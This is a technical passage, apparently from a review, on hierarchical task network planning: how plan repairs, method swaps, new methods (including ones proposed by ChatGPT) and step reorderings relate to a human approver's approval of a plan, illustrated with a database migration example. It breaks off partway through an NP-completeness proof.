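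The loose rule is therefore risky only when the restarted task has already begun. If none of its actions has run, replacing its decomposition gives a tree for the original tasks that still starts with the executed prefix, and the plan also satisfies the strict definition as long as the method preconditions hold. If some of its actions have run, a restart also discards the steps that were to follow them, as happened with closeLink. The travel planner in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* applies IPyHOPPER's procedure to itineraries in simulation and doesn't assume that the traveller has completed part of the trip. Before departure there is no executed prefix, so a restart cannot leave anything half done.

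### How the permitted repairs overlap

Zaidins and colleagues prove several results about which repairs each of the three algorithms could return. They call the strict procedure of Höller and colleagues Rewrite. They prove these results for idealised versions of the algorithms that could make any permitted choice, and they assume that all three start from the same plan at the same point.

The strict set and the loose sets can each include repairs that the other lacks. With the database move, there are loose repairs but no strict one. To see how there can be a strict repair but no loose one, suppose the library replaces method 2 with the method that opens the link, sends the data in small pieces and closes the link. Suppose also that the machine can open the link only when it is closed. On the strict definition, the open link counts as the first step of the new method, and the machine carries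 on with the small pieces. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER have to start Copy again from the current state, and they fail at once because the link is already open. Restarting from a task further up the tree also fails, since every way to carry out Switch includes opening the link.

The paper's proof uses a small abstract example with the same structure, in which a method was applicable in the initial state but isn't in the current one. Rewrite can reinterpret the executed action as part of that method, whereas SHOPFixer would have to begin the method now.

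IPyHOPPER can return every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer can't, because it checks fewer method preconditions. (One sentence in the proof has the two systems reversed.) SHOPFixer requires the preconditions of each remaining action to hold, and also those of each method at the point where the method begins. If the method's task is itself the first step of a larger method, the larger method's preconditions must hold too. IPyHOPPER checks method preconditions when it builds a new decomposition, but in the rest of the plan it checks only the preconditions of actions.

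Suppose the method for Retire had the precondition noLegalHold, meaning that no court has ordered the company to preserve the old server. A court then issues such an order during the copying. The action wipe needs only dataOnOld, so IPyHOPPER's simulation finishes without a failure and the plan continues. SHOPFixer detects that the precondition of the Retire method no longer holds and searches for another decomposition, but in this case it would find none.

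This difference matters for approval because method preconditions are a natural place to specify when a procedure is appropriate. A machine that ignores them might take an action that is physically possible but inappropriate, such as erasing data it should keep.

By a further theorem, SHOPFixer can return any repair that both Rewrite and IPyHOPPER can return. Rewrite plans the whole job under the method preconditions, so its plans already meet the requirement that SHOPFixer imposes and IPyHOPPER does not.

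### What the comparison measured

Zaidins and colleagues also ran the three algorithms on three benchmark domains from past planning competitions. Rovers (20 problems) involves collecting data on another planet, Satellite (20 problems) involves scheduling observations, and Openstacks (30 problems) involves filling orders in a factory. The researchers ran 50 batches in each domain, attempting every problem once per batch. Each run had one randomly chosen disturbance at a random point in the plan and was stopped if it reached 300 seconds. All three algorithms received the same plans and disturbances. Because no runnable version of Rewrite existed, the researchers wrote their own and combined it with the planner SHOP3.

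On Satellite, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER solved every case. Rewrite solved between 60 and 85 per cent of cases, depending on the problem, including all those in which the disturbance had not broken the plan. It never ran out of time, so each failure meant that no strict repair existed.

On Rovers, each algorithm had 1,000 runs, and the paper's supplementary table gives these totals:

| Algorithm | Solved | Proved unsolvable | Timed out |
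|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 902 | 91 | 7 |
| SHOPFixer | 973 | 14 | 13 |
| IPyHOPPER | 925 | 18 | 57 |

The main text instead gives 99 failures with 2 timeouts for Rewrite, 35 failures with 3 timeouts for SHOPFixer, and 97 failures with 78 timeouts for IPyHOPPER. These figures also appear in the earlier comparison by Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues, so they are probably left over from it. The table's totals match the newer paper's success rates for individual problems.

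Each algorithm used its own definition of repair, and a run counted as a success if the algorithm returned a valid repaired plan, so the "Solved" column is not a ranking. "Proved unsolvable" also depends on the algorithm's definition. On the first Rovers problem, Rewrite proved 8 of 50 runs unsolvable, while the other two algorithms solved all 50.

In the Satellite runs that Rewrite proved unsolvable, the other two algorithms still returned plans, all of which must violate the strict definition. On Rovers, Rewrite proved 91 runs unsolvable and SHOPFixer failed on only 27, so in at least 64 runs SHOPFixer returned a plan where no strict repair existed. A system that allowed loose repairs would have gone ahead in these cases without asking anyone to approve the change. It is hard to say how often this would happen outside the benchmarks, since the researchers chose the disturbances and adapted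 the domains.

On the third Rovers problem, IPyHOPPER reported 18 of the 50 runs as unsolvable, while SHOPFixer failed on only 14. SHOPFixer therefore found a repair in at least four runs that IPyHOPPER reported as unsolvable, although the theorems imply that IPyHOPPER should be able to find every repair SHOPFixer finds. The theorems cover the idealised algorithms, and the programs differ in detail. For example, SHOP3 uses path-finding rules to guide the rovers, and IPyHOPPER does not have these rules.

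The pattern reversed on Openstacks, where Rewrite and SHOPFixer solved all 1,500 runs and IPyHOPPER ran out of time on 45. The researchers had added an action that resets an order to "waiting" so that the disturbances would not make the problems unsolvable, and this action also gave Rewrite a legitimate way to recover. The Openstacks methods also leave most of the choice of actions to preconditions, so the executed prefix restricts the rest of the plan less. Rewrite's failures elsewhere may therefore be due as much to libraries without recovery steps as to the definition.

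Rewrite was the slowest of the three in every domain because it derives the executed part of the plan again. The researchers advise taking this result "with a large grain of salt" because nobody had tried to make the procedure efficient.

### When a retry stays inside the approval

Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues say that the strict definition suits libraries whose methods capture which sequences are correct, and that the loose one suits cases in which the exact path matters less. Most libraries contain both kinds of method, so asking what a particular failed attempt has left behind is more useful to an approver than picking one definition in advance.

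The first step of a simple test is to remove the abandoned attempt's executed actions from the complete record and check that what remains is a refinement of the approved plan. The second step is to look for leftovers, which are any differences between the state in which the retry begins and the state that would have held if the outside change had happened without the attempt.

If we remove openLink from the record of the database move, the rest is one of the 12 refinements. The attempt's only leftover effect is linkOpen. If it had left no effect, the record would differ from an approved refinement only by actions without a lasting effect in the model. It would then be pedantic to say that the machine had departed from the approved plan, even though it would have done so under the strict definition.

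Some leftover effects disappear during the retry. When the satellite loses its calibration, it is pointing at the phenomenon instead of in its original direction. The second calibration turns it back to the ground station, and the plan then continues as if the first calibration had never happened. The traveller at the closed railway station is in the wrong part of town only until the next bus ride. The approval seems to cover such cases too, provided the approver doesn't mind the extra time and the fare.

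Other leftovers stay until something removes them. The machine could run closeLink straight after the failure, and the state would then be the same as if the attempt had not been made. This adds a step that no method includes at that point, but the step restores a condition that the approved plan would have restored anyway. Leaving the link open is harder to defend, because an approver who accepted Copy accepted, at most, a link that is open during the transfer.

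Clean-up is not always possible. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman mention an earlier replanning method that assumed a system can restore facts to their initial values after a failure. They did not adopt this assumption because it doesn't hold in many real domains. If wipe has run, no action in the table brings the data back to the old server. If upload has run and the download then fails, deleteUpload can remove the fact dataAtFirm, but the firm has already had the data.

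Comparing states can also miss obligations that only the tree records. Suppose the toll library had a task "go to H" that starts from wherever the car is. If the machine restarted this task at G, the comparison would show a car in a different place and no unpaid toll. A more careful test would also check which unexecuted steps of the abandoned method the executed steps had made necessary. In method 1, they make closeLink necessary but not transfer. The formalism treats these two steps alike, so the modeller would have to mark the difference.

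Both definitions also miss repetition. If the mail server crashes after half the customers have received their notice, the machine might send it to everyone again. The final state would still contain customersTold, even though some customers had received the notice twice, because a set of facts doesn't record how often something has happened. Nor does either definition limit the number of failed attempts over a long series of disturbances.

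Some systems limit retries during execution. The acting engine RAE, described in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020), keeps a list of the methods it has already tried for a task. After a failure, it picks an untried method that is applicable in the current state. If none is left, it passes the failure up to the larger task. The paper stresses that this is not backtracking, because the world has changed since the first attempt. The list keeps RAE from repeating the same method endlessly, but it doesn't undo the effects of failed attempts.

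Modellers can avoid much of the uncertainty by adding likely retries to the library before anyone approves the plan. For the database move, they could add a method that turns Copy into openLink, closeLink, upload, download, deleteUpload. Switching to the storage firm after a blocked transfer would then satisfy the strict definition, as long as the machine closes the link first. The approver could also see this fallback in advance. Without a suitable precondition, however, the method would also let a machine open and close the link for no reason. Each point where an attempt might break off could also need its own method, which is a lot of work for failures that may never occur.

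If the library has no such method, a machine that closes the link before uploading anything removes the only leftover in the model. It is still unclear whether sending the data through a storage firm counts as the Copy that the approver accepted, but that doubt existed before the link was opened.

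## Using a different method for the same abstract task

On the refinement reading, approving Copy covers both of its methods, and nobody has to compare them. Any method the library lists for a task passes the test, so the test is reliable only if the listed methods are acceptable. Suppose the library also had a method that replaces BackUp with nothing. No later action needs snapshotVerified, so a plan without any backup would be executable and would count as a refinement of the five approved tasks.

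The formalism doesn't mark such a method as a mistake. One of Goldman's examples is a do-nothing method for getting an aircraft airborne, which is right if the aircraft is already flying. He points out that a sound planner never expands a method into an illegal plan, but that this doesn't show the method is good for its task.

*HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, by De Silva, Padgham and Sardina, discusses agents that pick recipes from a library while they act and try another when one fails. The paper treats the library as a record of the behaviour its programmer finds acceptable, so switching between its recipes is what the programmer intended. This is a reason to trust the list of methods, but the programmer who wrote method 2 may never have discussed it with the person who approved the database move.

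### Tasks that promise something

A second way to compare methods is to give the abstract task preconditions and effects of its own and ask whether each method lives up to them. Bercher, Höller and colleagues, in *More than a Name?*, survey the criteria that planning researchers have proposed for this. Their example is the task move(*obj*, *from*, *to*). It requires the object to be at *from*, and promises that the object will be at *to* and no longer at *from*. Its method has two steps:

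- pick requires an open hand and the object at *from*. Afterwards the hand is closed and holding the object, which is no longer at *from*.
- place requires the hand to be holding the object. Afterwards the hand is open and empty, and the object is at *to*.

A causal link joins the pick step to the place step because pick achieves the condition "holding the object", which place requires. In this formalism, the link also means that no step that would undo this condition can come between them.

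Below, pre(*n*) and eff(*n*) are the preconditions and effects of a task *n*. Each is a set of conditions, and a condition is a fact or a negated fact.

**Downward compatibility** is the weakest criterion. The method must mention everything the task mentions:

- for every *v* ∈ pre(*n*), some step *p* has *v* ∈ pre(*p*), and no causal link inside the method already supplies *v* to *p*;
- for every *v* ∈ eff(*n*), some step *p* has *v* ∈ eff(*p*).

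Downward compatibility doesn't require the promised effects to last, or ever to hold at the same time. Suppose Retire requires the old server to be on and to hold the data, and its promised effects are that the data is gone and the server is off. A new method runs powerOff, restart, wipe, because the wiping tool loads when the server starts up. Each promised effect is produced by one of the steps, so the method is downward compatible. But the server is off only while the data is still there, and it is on again by the time the data is gone, so the two effects never hold together.

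**Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion** looks at what happens when the method runs. They stated it for steps in a fixed order, and Bercher and colleagues adapted it to partial orders:

- the method is downward compatible;
- pre(*n*) ⊆ pre(*p*) for every step *p* that can come first;
- from every state that satisfies pre(*n*) and in which all linearisations can run without breaking a causal link, each of them ends in a state that satisfies eff(*n*), and at least one such starting state exists.

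**Yang's criterion** looks only at the steps and their order:

- for every *v* ∈ eff(*n*), some step *p* has *v* ∈ eff(*p*), and any other step that undoes *v* comes before *p*;
- for every *v* ∈ pre(*n*), some step *p* has *v* ∈ pre(*p*), and any other step that brings *v* about comes after *p*;
- if a step *p* needs *v*, and another step *q* undoes *v* and does not have to come after *p*, then some step *r* with *q* ≺ *r* ≺ *p* restores *v*.

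(In the printed formula for the last condition, the step that undoes *v* is also the one that restores it, which must be a slip.)

**Young, Pollack and Moore's criterion** asks whether the task's preconditions contribute to its effects. The method must be downward compatible, and for every *v* ∈ eff(*n*) there must be steps *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, each joined to the next by a causal link, such that *p*₁ needs some precondition of *n* and *v* ∈ eff(*p*ₖ). In the same way, a chain must lead from every precondition of *n* to one of its effects. A chain may consist of a single step. (This follows the survey's explanation in words. Its formula lets the chain start from any precondition of *p*₁.)

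To apply the criteria to the database move, suppose Copy has the precondition dataOnOld and the declared effect dataOnNew, and method 2 contains a causal link from upload to download. For comparison, suppose Copy also has a third method, with two steps joined by a causal link. The first step, stage, prepares the data on the old server and can run only before customers hear about the move, because the notice will set off a rush of downloads. The second step, release, sends the prepared data to the new server and can run only after customers have heard.

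| Method | Downward compatible | Biundo and Schattenberg | Yang | Young and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move: pick, place | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy: openLink, transfer, closeLink | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Copy: upload, download, deleteUpload | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy: stage, release | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Retire: powerOff, restart, wipe | yes | no | no | yes |

The method with stage and release fails Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion because there is no state from which both steps can run. The first step needs customersTold to be false, the second needs it to be true, and neither changes it. The method works within the approved plan because Notify can run between the two steps. Bercher and colleagues give an abstract example that likewise fails this criterion and passes the other three.

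Method 1, the direct transfer, fails the strictest of the four criteria because its first step, openLink, doesn't have dataOnOld as a precondition. The route through the storage firm passes all four. A modeller could fix Method 1 by adding dataOnOld to the preconditions of openLink, without changing what the method does.

For an approver, the valuable part of these definitions is Biundo and Schattenberg's requirement that all the promised effects hold at the end. But if the method contains abstract tasks, those tasks may have effects that their descriptions don't mention, and Bercher and colleagues note that one of these can still undo a promised effect. Ruling this out requires checking the method down to its actions.

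A further criterion, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, requires the task to list every precondition that any of its methods leaves open. For Copy, this would include bulkAllowed, which only method 1 needs. Copy would then have counted as impossible when the administrator blocked large transfers, even though method 2 could still run. So a task description that should still apply after a change of method can't list everything each method needs.

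None of the four criteria in the table requires a modeller to give an abstract task any preconditions or effects. Bercher and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any HTN problem so that its abstract tasks have no preconditions or effects, its methods meet all four criteria, and its solutions stay the same. Meeting the criteria therefore shows only that a method is consistent with the preconditions and effects declared for its task, which may be few or none.

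### Describing a task by the states it can reach

The criteria above compare a task's description with the steps of one method. In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed *angelic semantics*, which instead derives the description from all the task's methods. Lascarides (2020), in *Planning and Acting in the Real World II*, explains it with a trip to San Francisco airport. The task Go has two refinements. The traveller can drive to the long-term car park and take the shuttle, or take a taxi, which uses up her cash.

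Reach(*s*, *h*) is the set of states in which some refinement of task *h* can end if it starts in state *s*. For two tasks in a row,

Reach(*s*, [*h*₁, *h*₂]) = ⋃ Reach(*s′*, *h*₂), taken over all *s′* in Reach(*s*, *h*₁).

A plan achieves a goal if at least one state in its reachable set satisfies the goal. One state is enough because the planner chooses the refinement and can pick one that reaches that state. This is why the semantics is called "angelic".

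If the traveller starts at home with cash and her car, four combinations are conceivable on arrival:

| Cash | Car | Refinement that ends there |
|---|---|---|
| spent | at home | taxi |
| kept | at the airport | drive |
| kept | at home | none |
| spent | at the airport | none |

The exact set has two members, but exact sets are often too large to write down, so planners work with two approximations:

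Reach⁻(*s*, *h*) ⊆ Reach(*s*, *h*) ⊆ Reach⁺(*s*, *h*).

The optimistic set Reach⁺ contains every state that some refinement reaches, and may contain others. If we describe Go as "possibly spends the cash, possibly moves the car", we get all four rows. The pessimistic set Reach⁻ contains only reachable states but may omit some. For Go, it could contain only the driving row. The task can succeed if Reach⁻ contains a goal state, and will fail if Reach⁺ contains none. Otherwise, the planner has to examine the refinements.

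The same bounds give a test for swapping methods. Suppose the approver accepted *h* with the methods it had at the time, and the machine now wants to use a new method *m*. The new method leads to no new outcome if it can run and Reach(*s*, *m*) ⊆ Reach(*s*, *h*). With approximations:

- if Reach⁻(*s*, *m*) is not empty and Reach⁺(*s*, *m*) ⊆ Reach⁻(*s*, *h*), the method passes;
- if Reach⁻(*s*, *m*) contains a state outside Reach⁺(*s*, *h*), it fails;
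- otherwise the checker must compute the sets more precisely.

The set of states the method can reach must not be empty. Otherwise, a method that can't run would pass the subset test, because it reaches no states and the empty set is a subset of every set.

Three new ways of getting to the airport illustrate the test. Taking a bus that stops at a hotel a mile away ends outside Reach⁺, so it fails on that bound alone. Driving there and paying a valet in cash ends in the bottom row of the table, and getting a lift from a friend ends in the row above it. Both outcomes are inside Reach⁺ and outside Reach⁻, so the bounds can't decide either case, but the exact set excludes both. A checker that used only Reach⁺ would accept the valet plan, which the traveller might resent because it leaves her with neither cash nor a car at home. She would probably prefer the lift to either approved method. The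 test detects new outcomes, and she decides whether they are bad.

The test needs an adjustment after a failure. If method 1 were the only approved method for Copy, Reach(*s*, Copy) would be empty once the administrator had blocked large transfers, and every new method would fail just when the machine needed one. The fair comparison starts from the state *s*\* that the model predicted and then applies the outside change to each end state *t*:

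{(*t* \ *F*⁻) ∪ *F*⁺ : *t* ∈ Reach(*s*\*, *h*)}.

With this set, method 2 would pass even if someone had written it after the approval, because both methods add dataOnNew and change no other facts. The data's time with the storage firm is a side effect, and the test misses it because it compares only end states.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the rest of the plan will work either. Suppose the traveller needs cash for a train at her destination, and a planner accepts the whole trip because driving leaves her with cash. Then her car won't start. Taking a taxi is an approved refinement of Go and passes the test, but the fare leaves her unable to pay for the train. Goldman points out that the planner can make choices in its own favour during planning, but some of them go against it during execution. So when a method is swapped halfway through a job, the checker has to run the remaining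 tasks from every state the new method might end in.

Other tasks can also interfere with a method, so testing it on its own before a swap is safe only if no other task can run in the middle of it. Goldman describes a method for photographing a place on a map, which always succeeds when there is one target. Given two targets, a planner may interleave two copies of the method, so that the vehicle heads for one target, turns towards the other and then turns back. Goldman prevents this by protecting the vehicle's position while it approaches a target, which still lets it send data on the way. According to Bercher and colleagues, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's work covers only methods whose steps have a fixed order.

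### When a method's precondition must hold

De Silva and colleagues use preconditions to separate two methods for taking block *A* off block *B*. If nothing is on *A*, the robot picks it up and puts it on the table. Otherwise, the robot first unstacks the block on *A*, and any blocks above that one, in the same way. If somebody puts a block on *A* after the approval, the library already provides for the switch to the second method, although the robot now moves more blocks than the approver may have expected.

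Planners differ in when they require such a precondition to be true. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that must ship an order and also carry out maintenance on its loading bay. The two tasks can run in any order or overlap. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it, and the shipping method has the precondition that the bay is open. Planners in the SHOP family require the bay to be open when the first shipping action starts. HDDL, the language the International Planning Competition uses for its hierarchical problems, instead checks the precondition in a separate step, which can come at any point before that action. Under HDDL, the robot may check that the bay is open, close it for maintenance, and then load the order through the closed bay.

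Oates counts the difference in a small version of the problem. Shipping consists of an action *c* and a subtask made of *a* followed by *b*. Maintenance consists of *k*, which closes the bay, followed by *r*, which reopens it. Shipping and its subtask each require an open bay. The five actions have 5!/(2!·2!) = 30 permitted orderings, and HDDL accepts them all because both checks can come before the first action. The stricter reading excludes 11 orderings, leaving 19. In ten of the excluded orderings, *a* falls between *k* and *r*, so the subtask starts while the bay is closed. In the other, *k*, *c*, *r*, *a*, *b*, shipping starts while the bay is closed.

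The same library file can define two refinement spaces, depending on which planner uses it. Suppose method 1 for Copy may start only while traffic is low, and Notify raises traffic because customers rush to log in. Of the six positions for Notify, four are valid under HDDL and three under the stricter reading. The difference is the plan in which Notify comes directly before openLink, which only HDDL allows. An approver who read "only while traffic is low" would reasonably expect the stricter reading.

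Until Oates's paper, planners without built-in support for the stricter reading had no general way to enforce it when tasks could overlap. Oates proved that two additional facts, *free* and *lock*, are enough. The construction works as follows:

1. For each step that could come first in a method, make a version of the method with that step marked. If the marked step is abstract, the mark passes down to one of its own first steps, until it reaches an action.
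2. Before the method starts, a checking step tests the precondition. It also requires *free* and replaces it with *lock*.
3. While *lock* holds, the only things that can run are the checks of methods nested along the marked path and the marked action at its end.
4. The marked action replaces *lock* with *free*, and other tasks can continue.

In the database move, Notify would need *free*, so it could not come between the check and openLink. The rewritten problem has exactly the solutions that the stricter reading allows. Oates also proved this in the proof-checking language Lean. The rewritten problem's size is at most quadratic in the size of the original, and linear if the steps of every method have a fixed order. Any planner for ordinary HTN problems can therefore apply the stricter reading by solving the rewritten problem.

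Even under this reading, a condition is guaranteed only at the start of a method. One of the 19 accepted orderings is *a*, *k*, *b*, *r*, *c*, in which *b* runs while the bay is closed. If a condition has to last, the modeller must attach it to every action that depends on it.

The lock also doesn't prevent changes caused by the outside world. Goldman describes a rover that clears dust from its solar array, drives to a rock and starts drilling. The plan is correct, but a dust storm during the drive can cover the array again. He adds monitors to the plan, which specify the conditions the executing program should watch. After an outside change like this, a machine about to switch methods should test the new method's precondition in the current state, even if it held recently.

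### When no method works

Sometimes every method for an approved task fails, and the machine has to change the plan at a more abstract level. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the condition under which this never happens. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one without changing the abstract level.

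Suppose the database library contained only method 1 for Copy, but also had a task, Exempt, that asks the administrator to lift the block. After the failure, the five approved tasks still make sense at the abstract level, because the description of Copy mentions only dataOnOld and dataOnNew, but no refinement of them can run. A plan with Exempt before Copy would work, so a concrete solution exists and the hierarchy lacks the property. The machine can reach that solution only by changing the list of tasks the approver accepted, so it must ask her whichever method it chooses.

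Bacchus and Yang give syntactic conditions, checkable in polynomial time, that guarantee the property. The conditions apply to ABSTRIPS-style hierarchies, in which the planner ignores some preconditions to build an abstract problem and inserts actions to refine a solution. HTN methods work differently, so the conditions do not carry over directly.

The property is also rare. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, say that practical hierarchies often lack it, and model the consequences with a probability *p* that a plan at one level can be refined to the next. If each plan has *B* possible refinements, the probability *q* that a refinable plan turns out to have no complete chain of refinements *j* levels down follows from *q*₀ = 0 and

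*q*ⱼ₊₁ = (1 − *p* + *p* *q*ⱼ)^*B*.

With two refinements at each level and *p* = 0.5, the plan hits a dead end with probability 0.25 one level down, 0.39 two levels down and 0.48 three levels down. With *p* = 0.8, the probability three levels down is only 0.06. The model treats refinements as independent, which is optimistic for repair, since a single blocked network can disable several methods. But it suggests that plans approved far above the level of actions will have to go back to the approver more often unless the library has many workable alternatives.

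A particular plan can be safe even if its hierarchy lacks the property. If the pessimistic set Reach⁻ for the remaining approved tasks contains a goal state, some refinement of those tasks will succeed, and the machine doesn't need to change the abstract plan.

### Methods written after the approval

A machine that has run out of methods can also create a new one. De Silva and colleagues do this by planning with the abstract tasks already in the library. In their example, a Mars rover whose method has failed must send soil results from two places. The simplest new method is to drive to each place and perform the task "do soil experiment" there, but this breaks the radio connection after the first set of results and re-establishes it for the second. Their approach removes the redundant steps, so the rover opens the connection once and closes it at the end.

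The improved recipe reuses most of what the programmer wrote, but unlike any recipe shown for the rover, it keeps the connection open while the rover drives. The researchers assume that an open connection uses negligible battery power. If that were false, checking each reused piece separately would not reveal the problem, because each piece is acceptable and only the combination is new.

Language models can write methods from scratch. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) builds on ChatHTN, a planner that uses ChatGPT to break a task into actions when the library has no applicable method. Each task comes with preconditions and effects, because its name alone would not specify what the language model should achieve. For "rescue survivor", the declared effect is that the survivor is at the safe haven.

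The answers are sometimes wrong. If the proposed actions can't run, the planner backtracks. To catch actions that run but don't produce the declared effects, it inserts a *verifier task* after them. This task changes nothing and has those effects as its preconditions, so if they don't hold, it can't run and the planner rejects the proposal.

Once a proposal passes, the system turns it into a reusable method. It replaces particular names such as "Maria" with variables and works out a precondition by *goal regression*, which starts from the declared effects and goes backwards through the actions. At each action, it removes the facts the action adds and inserts the facts the action needs. If ChatGPT had proposed method 2 for Copy, the calculation would run:

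- after deleteUpload: {dataOnNew}
- before deleteUpload: {dataOnNew, dataAtFirm}
- before download: {dataAtFirm}
- before upload: {dataOnOld}

The new method would therefore have the precondition dataOnOld.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the system with GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, on a delivery domain and a search-and-rescue domain. For each domain, they wrote a complete method library, removed one method at a time, and ran ten random problems three times per removal. With learning, the system called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems as without it. Some of the removed methods belonged to top-level tasks, so ChatGPT might have to produce the whole plan for a single named task.

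The verifier checks only the declared effects. If ChatGPT had proposed upload and download without deleteUpload, dataOnNew would still be true at the end, and the system would have accepted the method, stored it and reused it for later moves. The customer data would stay with the storage firm each time.

A new method needs a stronger proof than this before it can inherit an old approval. Combining the criteria with the swap test gives five conditions, which must hold for every state in which the machine might start the method:

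1. The method's precondition holds immediately before its first action, and the method can run to the end, whatever other steps the plan allows in between.
2. When it ends, all the promised effects hold together, even after the checker has broken every abstract subtask down into actions.
3. Apart from the outside disturbance, it ends in a state that the approved methods could have produced.
4. The rest of the approved plan can run from that state.
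5. It respects any steps that the old methods contained because somebody ordered them.

ChatHTN checks that the actions can run, that the declared effects hold and that the later tasks can follow, but only in its model of the current situation. It does not check for new outcomes or missing orders.

The technician who carries the customer data across on a disk uses a method with two steps, writeDisk and loadDisk. This method makes dataOnNew true, so Switch can follow. It fails condition 3 because the data is still on the disk at the end, and neither approved method leaves a copy there. Adding eraseDisk fixes this. Condition 5 is harder to check. Somebody put deleteUpload into method 2 so that no stray copies would remain, and eraseDisk seems to serve the same purpose, but the library doesn't record that purpose. Either someone who knows why deleteUpload is there has to confirm the match, or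 the modeller has to write "no copies outside the company" into the description of Copy.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) sets a more demanding standard for the whole model. It maps every high-level action to a low-level program and every high-level fact to a low-level formula. The abstraction is sound if there is a suitable *bisimulation* between the two levels, which pairs their states so that each level can match the other's steps. People can then work out whether a plan will run and what it will achieve using only the abstract level, and rely on the machine to carry it out at the lower level. A new method changes the mapping, so someone would have to show again that the two levels match.

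All these proofs require a description of the abstract task. If the approver accepted Copy as a name with no description, the methods in the library at the time of approval are the only evidence of what it meant, so a method written later needs its own approval.

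## Reordering, adding and removing steps

A repair can also keep the methods but change when steps run, or whether they run at all. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) gave the standard definitions for changes of order in classical plans. A plan there is a set of actions *A* with a partial order ≺, and it is valid if every linearisation solves the problem. The definitions compare two valid plans with the same actions, *P* = (*A*, ≺) and *Q* = (*A*, ≺′).

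- *Q* is a *reordering* of *P*, however the two orders differ.
- *Q* is a *deordering* of *P* if, in addition, ≺′ ⊆ ≺.

A deordering can only remove order constraints, while a reordering can also add new ones. In Bäckström's example, a factory builds toy cars, and the plan mounts the wheels on the chassis before the top. The two mountings happen at different workstations and the chassis can only be in one place at a time, so one must come before the other. This means a reordering can swap them but a deordering can't. Mounting the top first finishes the car sooner, because the factory can inflate the tyres while the top goes on.

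Deordering, which only removes ordering constraints, is the milder change for a scheduler because the original sequence remains available. But for someone who has approved a plan, removing a constraint is more worrying than adding one, because it may allow sequences that the approved plan excluded, whereas a new constraint only rules some out. Whether a removal matters depends on where the constraint came from.

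### Where an order constraint comes from

The original plan for the database move is a sequence of nine actions:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink, transfer, closeLink, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

Nine actions form 36 pairs, and the sequence orders every pair. The approved plan accounts for 26 of these orderings. For example, both actions of BackUp must precede all three actions of Copy because BackUp precedes Copy. The methods account for another 5, such as wipe before powerOff. The last 5 place Notify after each of the first five actions, only because the machine had to put it somewhere in the sequence.

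Cause and effect between the actions is a separate source of order, which overlaps with the first two. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, list three causal reasons for putting action *a* before action *b*:

- *producer–consumer*: *a* makes a fact true that *b* needs;
- *consumer–threat*: *a* needs a fact that *b* deletes;
- *threat–producer*: *a* deletes a fact that *b* makes true again for some later action.

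In the database plan, these reasons require only 10 of the 36 constraints, including those that follow from chaining two others together:

| Source of the constraint | Ordered pairs | Also required by cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 26 | 6 |
| Methods | 5 | 4 |
| Machine's own choice | 5 | 0 |

A repair can drop a purely causal ordering constraint once the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose an open link takes up so much of the network that no email can leave. In the model, openLink deletes the fact mailWorks, closeLink restores it, and Notify requires it, so Notify has to run before openLink or after closeLink. If the machine uses method 2 instead, it never opens the link, and Notify can run at any time before Switch. The approver has no reason to object, because the restriction came only from the link.

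Constraints from the approved plan or a method stay in force even when a causal reason for them no longer applies. With method 1, openLink has to precede powerOff because openLink needs the old server to have power. With method 2, no other action in the model needs that power, so powerOff could otherwise come first. But the approved plan puts Retire after Switch, and that constraint still holds because it did not depend on openLink.

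Causal constraints also miss anything the modeller left out of the preconditions. Like wipe, transfer doesn't require the old server to be on, so the 10 causal constraints allow the machine to open the link, switch off the server and then copy the data from it.

### Four changes to the database plan

Moving Notify to the front gives another of the 12 refinements, so the reordered plan is still within the approved one. But this order may be unwise after a failure. Once the administrator has blocked large transfers, notifying customers early means telling them about a move that the machine may be unable to finish.

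Retiring the old server before Switch is outside even though every action can run, as the earlier case of a premature wipe showed.

Dropping verifySnapshot leaves eight actions that can all run, but no derivation produces this plan because the only method for BackUp includes verifySnapshot. Software for classical plans may make such cuts automatically. Minimum reordering, one of the techniques that Islam and colleagues compare, looks for the valid plan with the fewest order constraints and also removes redundant actions. It weights actions so heavily that removing one always counts for more than removing any number of constraints. If the stated goal were dataOnNew and liveOnNew, it would reduce the database move to openLink, transfer and Switch.

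The fourth change is the clean-up after the failed transfer, when the machine runs closeLink before switching to method 2. This step is sensible, but no method includes it, so under the refinement reading it belongs in the same category as dropping verifySnapshot.

### Whether one ordering must work or all of them

In the example with the blocked email, Notify has six possible positions, and two of them now fail because they fall between openLink and closeLink. Whether the network that leaves Notify free is still a solution depends on how many linearisations have to be executable. Under the definition by Geier and Bercher it is, since one executable linearisation is enough. Bäckström's definition of validity requires all of them to be executable, so the network becomes valid only once someone adds a constraint that puts Notify before openLink or after closeLink.

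The weaker definition does no harm if one program runs the steps in a sequence it has already tested. But when several machines share the work and each starts a step as soon as the constraints allow, they may run the steps in an order that fails. A network in which every linearisation works avoids this, and it also shows the approver more clearly what may happen.

The choice of definition affects how hard even a very simple request is. Behnke and colleagues ask whether a plan remains a solution if we add one ordering constraint and change nothing else. If only one linearisation has to work, this question is *NP-complete*, which means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponentially long on some inputs.

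The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is whether a given network *N* of actions has any executable linearisation. It builds a larger plan around *N*:

1. For every action in *N*, add a helper that has no preconditions and makes all the preconditions of that action true.
2. Add a marker called *end*, which must come after every action in *N*.
3. Add a marker called *begin*, which must come before every helper.

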